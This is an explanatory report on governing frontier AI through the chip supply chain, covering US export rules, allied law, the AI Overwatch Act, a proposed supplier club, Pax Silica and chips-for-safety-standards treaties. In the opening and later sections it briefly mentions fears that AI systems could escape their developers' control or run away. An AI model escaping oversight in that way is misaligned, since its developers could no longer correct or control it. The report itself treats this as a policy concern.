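# Multilateral agreements to govern frontier AI through its supply chain

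## The AI chip supply chain and how exports are controlled

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. Companies train and run these systems on AI chips, which are processors designed for the calculations AI requires. The computing power this takes is called compute. Engineers measure training compute in FLOP. One FLOP is a single arithmetic operation on decimal numbers, and a large training run uses more than 10^25 of them. Only a few firms in a few countries can make the chips, and even fewer can make the chipmaking machines. Some governments and researchers therefore propose international agreements that would govern frontier AI through this supply chain, by controlling who gets the chips and the tools to make them.

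Governments want some control over frontier AI because the same abilities that make it useful can make it dangerous. A model that writes software can also find ways to break into it. Armed forces want AI for intelligence and planning. Many researchers fear systems that could help amateurs make weapons or escape their developers' control. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November 2026 that Donald Trump and Xi Jinping had agreed to keep a human involved in any major military operation. In the same interview, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, he called the US technological lead the best defence against Chinese models that he said attackers were using.

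Those two remarks reflect different aims, which proposals for chip agreements often mix. One is to keep a rival behind, and the other is to stop anyone, at home or abroad, from building dangerous systems. Gina Raimondo, then US commerce secretary, expressed the first aim in December 2023 when she said of China, "No way are we going to let them catch up." The quotation comes from *Understanding U.S. Allies' Current Legal Authority*, a survey of export-control law by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank.

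Staying ahead of China and preventing a dangerous AI system call for different policies. For the first aim, the United States should sell chips freely to friendly countries, withhold them from China and let its own laboratories develop AI as fast as they can. For the second, a training run in California matters as much as one in Hangzhou, and China's consent is very valuable. Governments pursuing either aim need to know where the chips are and be able to withhold them, so the same controls can appear to serve both. So far, US rules have mostly served the aim of staying ahead.

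### From design to data centre

Much of the recent argument over chip exports concerns Nvidia's H200. Nvidia, which leads the market for AI chips, and its rival AMD are both American companies. Nvidia's engineers lay out the H200's tens of billions of transistors using design software, most of which comes from Synopsys and Cadence in the United States and the German-owned Siemens EDA. Nvidia has no chip factory, so it sends the design to TSMC in Taiwan, which, according to CSIS, produces over 90 percent of the world's advanced chips.

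TSMC prints the design onto silicon wafers layer by layer, using lithography machines that draw circuits with light. The most advanced machines use extreme ultraviolet light (EUV), and only ASML, in the Netherlands, sells them. ASML relies on optical parts from Carl Zeiss in Germany. The next most advanced type, immersion DUV, shines deep ultraviolet light through a film of water. ASML leads in these machines too, but Japan's Nikon also makes them. Between exposures, other tools deposit material, etch it away and inspect the result. American and Japanese firms, including Applied Materials and Tokyo Electron, are major suppliers of these tools.

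The H200 needs data delivered quickly, so it sits beside stacks of high-bandwidth memory, which is DRAM (ordinary working memory) layered and wired for fast data transfer. SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States make nearly all of this memory, and SK Hynix has long been the leader. CSIS cites an estimate that South Korea holds roughly half of the world's production capacity for DRAM of all kinds. TSMC then packages the chips by bonding processor and memory onto a common base, and Taiwan's ASE does similar work for other chip designers. Server makers mount the packaged chips in racks. Foxconn and Quanta in Taiwan do much of this work, and Dell and Supermicro in the United States sell finished systems.

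The servers end up in data centres, many of which belong to the largest American cloud companies, Amazon, Microsoft and Google. These companies rent out compute by the hour, so a customer in another country can use an H200 without importing one. The US government began to close this gap in export controls with a rule on remote access in November 2026.

In the AI chip supply chain, one company sells EUV machines, one dominates advanced fabrication and three make high-bandwidth memory, but anybody with money and electricity can own a data centre. So a government that wants to control EUV exports has to deal with only one exporter, while one that wants to know who is renting which server has to follow thousands of transactions across many countries. However, controls on the stages with few suppliers take longer to have an effect. A buyer refused finished chips loses compute this year, but a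 buyer refused a lithography machine loses chips only after its factory would have opened.

No country owns the whole supply chain. The consulting firm Accenture estimated that the inputs to a typical chip could cross borders about 70 times before reaching the customer. A US official conceded to Reuters in 2022 that American controls would "lose effectiveness over time" unless other countries joined. CSIS reports both points, which are the practical reason for wanting a multilateral arrangement.

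### How an export control works

An export control is a law that forbids sending listed goods, software or know-how abroad without a government licence. In the United States, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, controls chip exports. Its controls start from a list that describes items by what they can do. For AI chips the main measure is total processing performance, which is the chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. An H200 performs about 990 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so it scores about 15,800.

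Listing means that the exporter must apply for a licence, not that the export is banned. Officials then decide according to the review policy. Under a "presumption of denial", they refuse unless there is a special reason to approve, which in practice is a ban. Under "case-by-case" review, they weigh each application. A government can therefore open or close a market by changing the review policy, without changing the list.

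Lists of goods leave gaps, which BIS fills with other rules:

- An end-use rule covers goods that are not on the list when the buyer means to use them for a particular purpose. In October 2022 BIS applied one to advanced chipmaking in China, which it defined as logic chips at 16 nanometres or below, DRAM at 18 or below, and flash storage with at least 128 layers.
- The Entity List names firms that nobody may supply with goods under US jurisdiction without a licence. Huawei is on it.
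- A services control covers people. Since October 2022 American citizens and companies have needed a licence to help with advanced chipmaking in China, even where every machine in the plant is foreign.

The foreign direct product rule has the broadest reach. US law can apply even when a South Korean firm builds a chipmaking tool in South Korea and sells it to a Chinese factory. It applies if the tool is the direct product of US technology or software, or of equipment that is itself such a product. In December 2024, BIS extended the rule to foreign chipmaking tools that contain any US-origin chip, and it counted a chip as US-origin if American machines had helped to make it. According to CSIS, that definition covers effectively every chip in the world.

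Japan had no such rule in 2019, when it began to require licences for certain chipmaking chemicals bound for South Korea. Japanese firms legally avoided the requirement by moving production to their South Korean subsidiaries.

### What the allies' own law allows

Most allied countries built their export-control law around weapons of mass destruction and lists that international bodies such as the Wassenaar Arrangement adopt by consensus. The governments that host the rest of the chip supply chain therefore have fewer export-control powers than the United States. The table summarizes their legal position in early 2025 according to CSIS, which supports closer alignment with the United States, though its account of the statutes does not depend on that view.

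| Country | Power to control items outside the international lists | List of barred firms | End-use rules for unlisted goods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Netherlands | Yes, for public security or human rights, under Article 9 of the EU's Dual-Use Regulation | None | Weapons of mass destruction, military uses, cyber-surveillance |
| Germany | Yes, under Article 9 and its own Foreign Trade and Payments Act | None | Same EU rules |
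| Japan | Yes, where an export would obstruct international peace and security | Yes, for weapons of mass destruction and certain military uses | Weapons of mass destruction |
| South Korea | Potentially, since August 2024, for items that a smaller group of countries controls together | Yes, on the basis of UN sanctions | Weapons of mass destruction |
| Taiwan | Yes; it also restricts 12 categories of chipmaking equipment to China | Yes | Weapons of mass destruction |

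None of the five has a real equivalent of the foreign direct product rule, and none had publicly barred Chinese AI and chip firms in the way the United States has. Targeting a single country with export controls is also awkward. German officials told CSIS that their controls apply in principle to all destinations and that singling out one country requires sanctions, which at EU level need a unanimous vote of the member states. South Korea and Taiwan partly compensate for these limits with other laws. A South Korean company needs ministry approval to export any of 76 "national core technologies", and Taiwan screens its chipmakers' investments in mainland China and reviews the travel of engineers in sensitive fields.

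Still, law explains only part of the difference, because all five can put AI chips and chipmaking tools on a control list. The Dutch and Japanese governments did so for tools in 2023, using powers they already had.

### US chip rules since 2022

American policy has changed direction several times in four years.

- October 2022: the Biden administration banned sales of high-end AI chips to any buyer in China and restricted chipmaking tools. Nvidia answered with slightly slower chips for Chinese customers, which BIS later judged to offer "nearly comparable" capability for training AI.
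- October 2023: BIS widened the limits to catch those chips. They included the H800, on which the Chinese company DeepSeek trained its R1 model.
- January 2025: the AI Diffusion Rule set licensing terms for AI chips worldwide, with different limits for different groups of countries, and for the first time controlled model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. The European Commission objected that the EU should be able to buy American chips without limits.
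- May 2025: the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule. Nvidia had called it a product of "doomer science fiction", according to Transformer's *What the GAIN AI Act could mean for chip exports*.

In April 2025, shortly before the rescission, the same administration restricted the H20, a slower chip that Nvidia had designed for China to fit the existing limits. Nvidia wrote down $4.5 billion of inventory, according to Observer's *Nvidia Posts Record Revenue But Faces $4.5B Hit from China Chip Ban* (2025). By August, Trump had lifted the ban in return for 15 percent of the revenue from the chip. Nvidia's finance chief said Washington had published no regulation to put the deal into law, and by then the Chinese government had reportedly banned the chip on security grounds, according to Observer's *Nvidia Tops Wall Street Estimates* (2025).

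The H200 followed much the same course on a larger scale. On 8 December 2025 Trump announced that Nvidia could sell it to China for a 25 percent fee. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for chips with total processing performance below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. The rule took effect on 15 January 2026, the day it was published, without a prior public comment period.

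The conditions limited shipments of a chip to China and Macau to half the number that the maker had shipped to customers in the United States. The exporter had to certify that the sales would not delay any American order, the Chinese buyer had to screen its own customers, and an independent American laboratory had to test samples from each shipment in the United States. The easier review applied only to exports from the United States, so an H200 made at TSMC's factory in Taiwan had to pass through the United States, where it incurred a 25 percent tariff, before going to China. The conditions did not address how safely the buyer trains or tests AI systems.

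Whether the sales made sense for the United States depends partly on whether chips are scarce. Gregory Allen of CSIS told Transformer in 2025 that TSMC's output limited the supply and that any Nvidia chip sold to China would mean one fewer for customers elsewhere. Nvidia disputed that there was a shortage, and its chief executive, Jensen Huang, argued that keeping American firms out of China would help their Chinese competitors.

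Few of the chips arrived. The US government approved ten Chinese buyers, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, but the Chinese government withheld permission for large imports while pushing companies towards domestic processors. According to Reuters reporting cited in Republic World's *Nvidia Stops Shipping US-Approved H200 AI Chips To China*, about 600,000 H200s were sitting in Hong Kong in November 2026, and several large internet companies had received only about 10,000 each. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed H200-family chips to China in the quarter to 25 October, about 2 percent of its revenue. On 17 November it said it had stopped shipping them.

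The company gave no reason. CBS News' *Nvidia says it will stop selling some AI data center chips* reports that one market analyst told Agence France-Presse the company seemed to want to reassure American regulators, who were then scrutinizing its China business. Bessent spoke of a "paucity of orders" from China. The pile in Hong Kong suggests that the Chinese government was more responsible for the hold-up than the buyers were. Any scheme that offers chips as a reward has to account for the possibility that the importing state will refuse them.

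### What the AI Overwatch Act would change

Trump announced the H200 sales and BIS wrote the rule for them without a vote in Congress, and the executive branch could reverse the policy the same way. The U.S. Senate's *AI OVERWATCH Act* (2026), which a bipartisan group introduced on 30 April 2026, would replace much of that discretion with statutory rules. It divides data-centre chips into two tiers, and the government would have to refuse every licence to sell the upper tier to China, Russia, Iran, North Korea, Cuba and any other country that the secretary of state adds from an existing list. The upper tier covers chips that score 21,000 or more, including Nvidia's newer Blackwell line, and chips that first went on sale after 1 January 2026 and score 4,800 or more. Because newer chips face the lower threshold, Nvidia could no longer get around the ban by designing a chip for China that scores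 just under 21,000.

The H200 falls in the lower tier, where sales would remain possible but slow. BIS would have to send Congress each application at least 30 days before approving it, and certify that the sale would not aid the buyer's military or intelligence services or erode the American lead in total installed computing power. The bill as introduced gives the congressional committees time to review each application but no vote on it. The bill would also cancel all existing licences and freeze new ones until two weeks after the administration delivers an "American Artificial Intelligence Victory Strategy". It sets no deadline for that strategy, so a slow administration could prolong the freeze.

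The version that congressional leaders agreed in December 2026 to attach to the annual defence bill would block sales of Blackwell-class chips for at least 18 months, according to the reporter Maggie Eastland. It also adds provisions against Chinese firms remotely using chips in overseas data centres.

The Senate text would loosen controls for friendly countries. "Trusted" American companies could send chips without a licence to any country that isn't restricted, as long as the company or its subsidiary keeps ownership and control of them. To count as trusted, a company would have to keep most of its computing power in the United States, meet security standards and submit to annual audits or attestations. BIS would also have to consider extending the exemption to certain allied countries. The text does not require those countries to adopt matching export controls in return.

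## The case for a club of supplier governments

American chip controls work only as well as other producing countries allow, and the AI Overwatch Act would require nothing of those countries. In a supplier club, producing countries would agree to control the same exports in the same way.

Advocates point to what happens when one country restricts exports alone. In the 1990s the Chinese government launched Project 909 to build up a domestic chip industry. Japanese, Dutch and German firms sold it chipmaking tools while US officials were still discussing whether to license the American equivalents. Sujai Shivakumar, Charles Wessner and Hideki Tomoshige feared this would happen again, and they recount the episode in CSIS's *Toward a New Multilateral Export Control Regime*, written soon after the US export rules of October 2022. Applied Materials had just cut its quarterly sales forecast by about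 $400 million. Peter Wennink, then ASML's chief executive, said Chinese customers could find alternatives to some American tools in Japan, Singapore and the Netherlands.

Backfill occurs when one country's firms make sales that another country has forbidden its own firms to make. If the United States bars a toolmaker from selling to a Chinese factory and a foreign competitor makes the sale instead, the factory still gets its machine, and the competitor gets revenue that would have paid for the American firm's research. If every capable foreign supplier refuses at once, the factory has only the tools that Chinese firms can make. The argument for joint controls is strongest for lithography, where one or two companies make the machines, and weaker for tools that many firms can build.

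The United States, the Netherlands and Japan showed in 2023 that supplier governments can act together. In *Choking on Export Controls?* (2025), Emily Kilcrease of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, called their alignment a political success because the three governments imposed joint controls in peacetime, outside any existing regime, to deal with a problem specific to China. She also called it "a single tactical victory". Japan and the Netherlands never matched every American control and did not, for example, bar their citizens from working in advanced Chinese chip factories.

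Timing was another weakness. The Dutch government did not require licences for older immersion DUV machines until September 2024, and Chinese firms stockpiled them in the meantime, according to Just Security's *It Takes More Than Two to Tango*, a 2026 proposal for a standing club. If members changed their rules on the same day, buyers would not have this extra time to stockpile.

### How the club would work

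Just Security proposes a club of the United States, Japan, the Netherlands, Germany, South Korea and Taiwan. They would begin by controlling chipmaking tools and later extend their controls to the rest of the chip supply chain. The proposal is modeled on CoCom, the informal committee through which the United States and 16 allies restricted exports to the Soviet bloc. Controls on tools take effect slowly, so the club would do little about frontier AI at first.

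The members' first job would be to agree on a list precise enough for Dutch and Japanese officials to classify the same machine the same way. The United States has struggled to write such a list even on its own. Congress told BIS in 2018 to identify emerging technologies that needed controls. Four years later, Shivakumar and colleagues complained that the exact requirements for some of them were still missing.

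A common list would not be enough, because two governments with identical lists can still make opposite decisions about the same buyer. Members would also need a common licensing policy for each item and destination, which would constrain the United States as well. In January 2026, BIS moved the H200 from presumed denial to case-by-case review without consulting any club. A partner that had given up its own sales to match the earlier policy would have had good reason to object. Just Security mostly treats American policy as the standard that allies should meet, which leaves this problem unsolved.

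Suppose a Chinese factory applies to buy an immersion DUV machine from ASML, the Dutch government refuses, and the factory then tries Nikon. If the club required members to report refused licences, Dutch officials would tell the other members who the buyer was, what it wanted and why they refused. Japan would then have to refuse too, or at least consult the Dutch before approving a sale. Members would also promise not to backfill, which would cover close substitutes that the original refusal did not name. Shivakumar and colleagues would also have members notify one another before exports. A partner could then object before the machine shipped, though companies might dislike letting foreign governments see their order books.

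The same CSIS paper recommends that members coordinate customs work and checks on end users worldwide. Diversion, the movement of controlled goods to a buyer or use that the licence does not allow, often runs through third countries where a single exporting government has few staff.

A club would appeal to members because their firms would face the same restrictions and compliance costs as their rivals. Just Security also argues that matching national controls would make the foreign direct product rule unnecessary. In April 2026 the Chinese government gave itself the power to forbid companies operating in China from obeying foreign rules whose reach it considers unjustified. ASML could therefore have to break either American or Chinese law. If the Dutch restricted the same machines under Dutch law, the United States would not need to apply its rule to them. That would remove the legal conflict,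 but the Chinese government could still punish the Netherlands by other means, such as its controls on rare earths.

Two bills that the House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced in April 2026 would push allies towards such a club. The STRIDE Act would direct the State Department to agree with allies on shared objectives across the supply chain, including chemicals and specialty gases. The MATCH Act would give allies 240 days to align their restrictions on Chinese chipmakers, after which the Commerce Department would claim jurisdiction over the tools they export. The Dutch cabinet opposes the MATCH Act as an infringement of the country's sovereignty. Trade deals offer a gentler way to win cooperation. According to Just Security, Taiwan's agreement with the United States gives it better terms of trade and obliges it to write the foreign direct product rule into its export law.

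### Membership and voting

How much a six-member club could control depends on how many suppliers it leaves out. *Tech race*, published by the European Council on Foreign Relations, reports that the G7 and EU economies, South Korea and Taiwan supplied 81 percent of China's imports of chipmaking tools in 2024, down from 89 percent a decade earlier. It attributes most of the decline to sales gained by Singapore and Malaysia. The loss of control is smaller than these figures suggest, because American toolmakers run factories in both countries and American law still applies to much of what they make there. The decline nevertheless supports the wider membership that Shivakumar and colleagues favour, which includes Singapore and Israel alongside Taiwan.

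Every extra member makes agreement harder if the club decides by consensus. The Wassenaar Arrangement, the 42-member body that succeeded CoCom, works this way, and according to Just Security, Russia's vetoes have blocked new controls there since 2022. Six allies would disagree less often, but any one of them could still block adding an item to the list or removing an obsolete one. Removals matter for chips because a performance limit that covers the best processor this year may apply to ordinary ones in three years.

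Weighted voting would remove each member's automatic veto. If votes were proportional to each country's share of the group's tool sales to China, the ECFR figures would give Japan about 37 percent of the votes (30 of the group's 81 points) and the Netherlands about 26 percent (21 points). Under a two-thirds rule, Japan could still block any control by itself, but the Netherlands could not, and it might have to halt ASML's sales after voting against the control. A government that objects to the MATCH Act on sovereignty grounds is unlikely to accept that.

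Another option is to let only the countries that host a layer of the supply chain vote on its controls. The Netherlands and Japan would settle the rules for immersion DUV, and South Korea and the United States those for high-bandwidth memory. These groups would be small and expert. However, China could retaliate against members that had no vote, and the group for AI chips might be only the United States and Taiwan, which would leave the other members no say over a decision like the one on the H200. As a compromise, each layer's hosts could draft the technical entries and all members could adopt them by consensus, with entries expiring unless the members renew them. This would keep every government's veto but stop one member from preserving an outdated control.

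### Pax Silica and the San Francisco Declaration

The existing body closest to such a club is Pax Silica, a US-led initiative on technology supply chains. Jacob Helberg, the US under secretary of state for economic affairs, launched it in Washington in December 2025 with representatives of allied governments, including Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and Israel, VOA reports. It had seven founding signatories, according to Verfassungsblog (2026). Qatar and the United Arab Emirates joined before India, according to Science|Business' *Pax Silica is an attempt to circumvent China*. By its second summit in June 2026, it had 24 signatories. Ten joined at about that time, including the EU, Germany and the Netherlands. Italy followed on 31 July, according to Key4biz's *Pax Silica, l'UE frena l'ampliamento del patto voluto dagli USA*.

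Joining Pax Silica did not require a government to change its export policy. The European Commission confirmed that the founding declaration is not legally binding, according to Newswav's *The EU is set to join US-led chip alliance 'Pax Silica'*. The Dutch trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, announced his country's membership and lobbied against the MATCH Act on the same visit to Washington, according to IO+'s *Netherlands joins Pax Silica amid ASML export control row* (2026).

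On 15 November 2026 ten members signed a further text, the San Francisco Declaration on the Secure Foundations of Enduring Prosperity. They were the United States, Australia, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea, the United Arab Emirates and the United Kingdom. The State Department's introduction, which appears with the full text in Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026), lists five proposed working groups:

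- pro-innovation policy frameworks
- adoption of "super intelligence" in key sectors
- supply chain cooperation
- safe harbours and supply chain security hubs
- security and resilience

The Trump administration prefers the term "super intelligence", which for some participants means artificial intelligence, according to a footnote. Officials at the meeting discussed what the groups could deliver over the next six months, according to the Emirati state news agency WAM (2026).

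The Declaration consists mostly of shared beliefs about economic security and two broad definitions. "Sensitive technologies" covers goods, software, materials and knowledge whose acquisition by "hostile actors" would bring a meaningful military advantage or undue economic leverage. "Critical infrastructure" extends to ports, energy and digital platforms. The words "chip", "export", "licence" and "China" do not appear. The signatories reaffirm cooperation on enforcing "our respective policies", so each government keeps its existing rules, and the Declaration gives officials no guidance on whether to license a particular item, such as an etching machine.

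Press accounts agree that the Declaration imposes no obligations. ifeng's *美国联合9国签署AI供应链安全宣言，欧盟准备跟进* (2026), a Chinese-language report that draws on the Financial Times and Euronews, finds no unified control list and no legally binding system of joint export limits. Key4biz's *Pax Silica USA e "dichiarazione di San Francisco"* describes the Declaration as a non-binding political understanding that allocates no money. The Declaration also contains no common licensing policy, no provision for signatories to notify each other of refused licences, and no promise not to supply what another signatory has refused to export. The working groups could add these later, but none of their titles mentions export controls.

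Even so, European governments hesitated, objecting to the vague definitions and to possible limits on their freedom to regulate, according to Euronews' *Trump's upgrade of US-led AI alliance runs into European resistance* (2026). Key4biz reports that some feared the US government would use broad terms to justify new restrictions and then press allies to follow. The EU was also wary of the working group on pro-innovation policy, which the US could use to put pressure on the EU's AI law. That group is a bad sign for anyone who hopes a supplier club will make AI safer, because it would most likely loosen AI rules.

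EU governments authorized the European Commission on 11 November to negotiate the text, but the Commission did not get authority to sign in time for the ceremony. Helberg expected it to sign the following week with Germany, Sweden and the Netherlands, according to News' *US, 9 partners sign agreement to secure AI supply chains* (2026). It is unclear whether any of the four has signed. Of the six countries in the Just Security design, only the United States, Japan and South Korea signed in San Francisco.

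### What a new regime needs

In CSIS's *Notes on Creating an Export Control Regime*, written in late 2022, James A. Lewis draws on experience of earlier negotiations to set out requirements for turning such beginnings into a regime. The first is a problem that the partners share. He recommends building the case on China's predatory trade practices, theft of intellectual property and economic coercion, and argues that neither preserving American technological dominance nor a crusade to decouple from China would qualify. The San Francisco Declaration follows much of this advice by referring to coercion and "non-market policies". But coercion is more a reason to diversify suppliers than to withhold AI chips. A danger from frontier AI itself might be a better shared problem, because an attack by a runaway or misused system would threaten the Netherlands and South Korea too. That danger would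 also justify controls on American laboratories, which none of these club designs proposes.

Lewis also asks for new concepts. He thought performance thresholds and hardware controls were a 1980s approach, poorly suited to software and research. AI makes his point more pressing, because a customer can rent compute remotely and a thief can copy a finished model's weights without moving a chip. Yet thresholds have one advantage for a club, because a laboratory can test whether a chip exceeds them. Broader rules about a buyer's purpose depend on judgement, and governments with different interests will judge the same buyer differently.

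In his account, a president should announce the initiative, and a white paper should immediately follow with proposals on membership, meetings and scope. "The more general the proposals, the less chance of success," he writes. Pax Silica has a committed champion in Helberg, who is senior enough for serious negotiation, but its latest text is very general. Trump's own chip diplomacy has also conflicted with the initiative, since he opened H200 sales to China four days before the group's founding summit.

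Partners should also hold visible roles. In the Wassenaar negotiations, the Americans had the Dutch chair the plenary, the Norwegians chair the working group on guidelines, and the Germans chair the working group on the control list. Everyone knew that the initiative was American, but the arrangement built support. The Declaration names no chairs for its five groups, so the United States could still give those roles to partners. The Dutch would be an obvious choice to chair the list group, but that offer would be hard to make while Congress considers the MATCH Act.

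Lewis also wants to link the controls to a larger security agenda so that partners gain something more from joining, and he suggests cooperation on intelligence and emerging technologies. Kilcrease thinks goodwill from joint sanctions on Russia helped produce the 2023 alignment, and there is less goodwill in a relationship strained by tariffs and threats of extraterritorial law. For AI, the most valuable thing the United States could offer is reliable access to advanced chips. European governments remember that the AI Diffusion Rule would have limited that access for some EU members.

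His rule that only states should take part is harder to apply to AI than to older technologies. Governments can keep companies out of the negotiations, as they did for Wassenaar, but Nvidia, ASML and TSMC know far more than most officials about what a given machine or chip can do. Shivakumar and colleagues want regular consultation with companies for this reason. States could consult companies on the technical entries and still make the decisions themselves.

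Lewis prefers a small group of countries that make the technology and share political principles. He cites the Missile Technology Control Regime, which restricts missile exports and began with only a few members. Pax Silica, by contrast, includes Qatar, which makes no advanced chips, but gives Taiwan only guest status, according to the Elcano Royal Institute's *Pax Silica*. The United States can partly make up for Taiwan's limited status through their separate trade agreement. But that agreement binds Taiwan to American rules without giving it a vote on the club's shared rules, even though Taiwan's TSMC makes most of the chips the club would exist to control.

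## The case for trading chips for safety standards

Under an access-for-standards agreement, only states that adopt and enforce common AI safety rules could buy advanced chips. Members of a supplier club, by contrast, refuse chips to a buyer because of who the buyer is, so the buyer could not gain access by making its AI industry safer.

Countries have reason to make such an agreement because AI accidents and attacks cross borders. Suppose Japan makes developers test whether their models can help with cyberattacks, and a nearby country requires nothing. A developer that finds the tests slow can move its training to the neighbour, taking its investment out of Japan, and criminals can still use the finished model against Japanese hospitals. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) calls such a neighbour a "compute haven", by analogy with a tax haven.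 If every country that makes advanced chips refuses to supply havens, lax rules no longer attract developers, because they can't get the chips they need to train models there.

Chips suit this purpose better than data or algorithms because governments can count, track and withhold them, as Baker points out in *International law and advanced AI* (2024). The rules would also leave nearly all of the chip trade alone, since Belfield and his co-authors estimate that only about one chip in 400,000 is a state-of-the-art AI chip. These chips age quickly, so suppliers would still have leverage after the first sale. A country that bought them and then repealed its AI law would soon need the next generation to keep up. This case assumes that frontier AI keeps needing more compute, and Belfield says his proposals would be much less compelling if it did not.

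The January 2026 rule on H200 sales to China already required buyers to have adequate security procedures, according to Centre Law Group's *BIS Opens Door for Nvidia H200 & AMD MI325X Exports to China*. An access-for-standards agreement would go further and make access depend on how the buyer's government supervises AI.

### Three designs

Belfield proposes two linked institutions, an International AI Agency and a Secure Chips Agreement. *Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe, 2024) proposes a pact that the United States and its democratic allies would lead and most other states could join. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes an International AI Organization that certifies states rather than firms.

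| Design | Who decides | What members withhold | What members share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belfield | The Agency sets and monitors safeguards; chip exporters act on the results | Large quantities of the best AI chips and the equipment to make them | Research, skills, computing infrastructure and public-interest projects |
| O'Keefe | Member states negotiate standards and enact them; a central organization and other members check | Chips, large amounts of cloud computing and the weights of high-risk models | Access to models, computing capacity, technical help and cash |
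| Trager and colleagues | The Organization certifies states; each state decides on its own exports | Markets for AI products and, optionally, chips and other AI inputs | Monitoring of firms, help for regulators and safe AI technology |

Belfield's proposed system starts with national law. A government would first require companies to notify it of training runs above 10^26 FLOP. Later it would demand a risk assessment and might refuse permission to start. It would also collect usage reports from large data centres and could block the release of a model that failed its tests. The International AI Agency would then turn these national rules into common safeguards, much as the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) does for nuclear power. At first the agency would only check that companies had published what they promised, and later it would audit data centres.

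Meanwhile the chip-producing countries would set up a registry of advanced chips. Belfield thinks reports from Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta would be enough to begin. The last step, the Secure Chips Agreement, borrows from the Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which states that give up nuclear weapons get help with nuclear energy. Its members would stop exporting large quantities of the best chips to any state that did not meet the Agency's safeguards, and a state could regain access by complying.

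Belfield is vague about who rules on compliance. The Agency would help monitor it, but he writes that the participating states could "reassess" a country that improves, which suggests the suppliers would make the final decision. An importer would find a ruling from an international agency much easier to accept than one from Washington.

Members of O'Keefe's pact would commit to regulating frontier AI at home, sharing its benefits, and keeping high-risk systems out of non-members' hands. The pact would leave a model to national law if tests show that it lacks dangerous capabilities. O'Keefe doubts that governments would let an international regulator run their AI industries, so each state would write the agreed standards into its own law. Experts from the central organization would then inspect or evaluate the results, and members would review one another. He also expects the United States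 and other powerful members to use their own intelligence services and police to look for lapses. A state that broke the rules would risk expulsion and the loss of chips and software.

Trager and colleagues take their model from civil aviation, shipping and the Financial Action Task Force, which sets rules against money laundering and lists the countries that fall short. Their Organization would ask whether a country's law meets the international standards and whether its regulator can enforce that law. In the version they sketch, a certified country would require licences for:

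- models trained with more than about 10^24 FLOP
- firms that train models above a set amount of compute
- data centres with more than about 1,000 advanced chips

The thresholds are reasonably consistent with each other. A thousand H200s running at 40 percent of their peak speed would perform 10^24 operations in about 29 days. A licensed data centre could not rent chips to an unlicensed firm or project, so a developer could not avoid the rules by renting.

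Trade would depend on certification. Trager and colleagues propose that, to be certified, a state must ban imports of AI products whose supply chains include uncertified countries and ban chip exports to those countries. Punishment for breaking the agreement would then be automatic unless governments found the political will to stop it, whereas they usually need that will to punish a state at all. The danger is that one large market might leave and others might follow. In *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI*, Trager, Kreps and Harack suggest that a few major players could start the scheme and let the trade rules draw in the rest.

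The import ban could put pressure on a country that already has chips or can make its own, which an export ban cannot do. But an import ban would be hard to apply, because customs officers cannot see which model helped to design an engine or write its software. A ban on selling access to an uncertified country's models would be more practical than a ban on every product those models had helped to make.

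### What importing states would get

Permission to buy chips is worth little to a country that cannot afford them. O'Keefe would therefore let recipient states choose from several benefits, including subsidized use of frontier models, help adapting them to local needs, computing capacity reserved for running them, training for local experts, and cash. He wants these states to help draft the offer from the start, partly because many of them think the IAEA's programmes delivered less than they promised. Belfield reports that France's national AI commission recommended a €500 million international fund for public-interest AI and a "1% AI" scheme to pay for computing infrastructure in developing countries, which gives some idea of the possible scale.

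The form of the benefit affects how well the agreement holds. A supplier can cut off a subsidized online service the day a recipient breaks the rules, but it cannot take back model weights and would struggle to recover chips from another country's data centre. O'Keefe warns that a state might leave the pact and keep what it had received. Online services are therefore safer for suppliers, but importers want chips in their own countries so that they do not depend on a foreign provider.

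A commentary in JOLT Digest, from Harvard's law and technology journal, raises the question of what the United States would gain by sharing its most advanced AI with countries that might give nothing back. O'Keefe answers that sharing rewards other states for accepting regulation and gives them an alternative to Chinese development aid. This is a good reason to share access to models, but a weaker reason to share their weights, which a recipient could pass on.

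### Common standards and how many of them exist

The three designs leave the exact standards to later negotiation, but the proposals point to four main requirements:

- Developers test models for dangerous abilities, such as helping to make biological weapons or carry out cyberattacks, during training as well as before release.
- They tell the regulator about large training runs in advance, while data centres report their chips and their largest customers.
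- They protect model weights from theft. Belfield suggests using a five-level scale from the research organization RAND. In 2024 he wrote that no company had reached level 3, which should stop criminal gangs and disloyal employees.
- They report serious incidents. Baker suggests that governments could also have to warn one another when a model crosses an agreed capability threshold.

Governments would have to agree on which models these duties cover. Trager and colleagues suggested a threshold of 10^24 FLOP, the EU's AI Act uses 10^25 for its strictest duties, and President Biden's 2023 executive order, which Trump later revoked, used 10^26, a hundred times the lowest figure. Any fixed threshold also goes out of date, because better algorithms produce more capable models with the same compute. To adjust it, regulators need to know how fast algorithms are improving, which companies prefer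 to keep secret.

Common standards would save the most work if members also accepted each other's tests and licences, an arrangement called mutual recognition. A developer that passed an approved cyber test in Singapore would not have to repeat it in Japan. Belfield expects companies to welcome this, since they would rather not give the same information to a dozen governments in slightly different forms. Japan, however, would have to trust Singapore's regulator. Certification is meant to supply that trust, but aviation suggests that it will do so only partly, since the United States runs its own assessments of other countries' safety oversight alongside those of the UN aviation agency.

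Some of this existed by 2026. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, comes closest to a common rulebook. Companies can follow it to show that they meet their duties under the AI Act, and its safety chapter covers risk assessment, the security of model weights and incident reports. Chatham House, the London think tank, says most major AI companies have agreed to follow the Code, but calls it "highly contested and non-binding". The duties in the Act itself are binding. Because the Code is addressed to developers, it offers no method for judging whether another country's regulator is competent.

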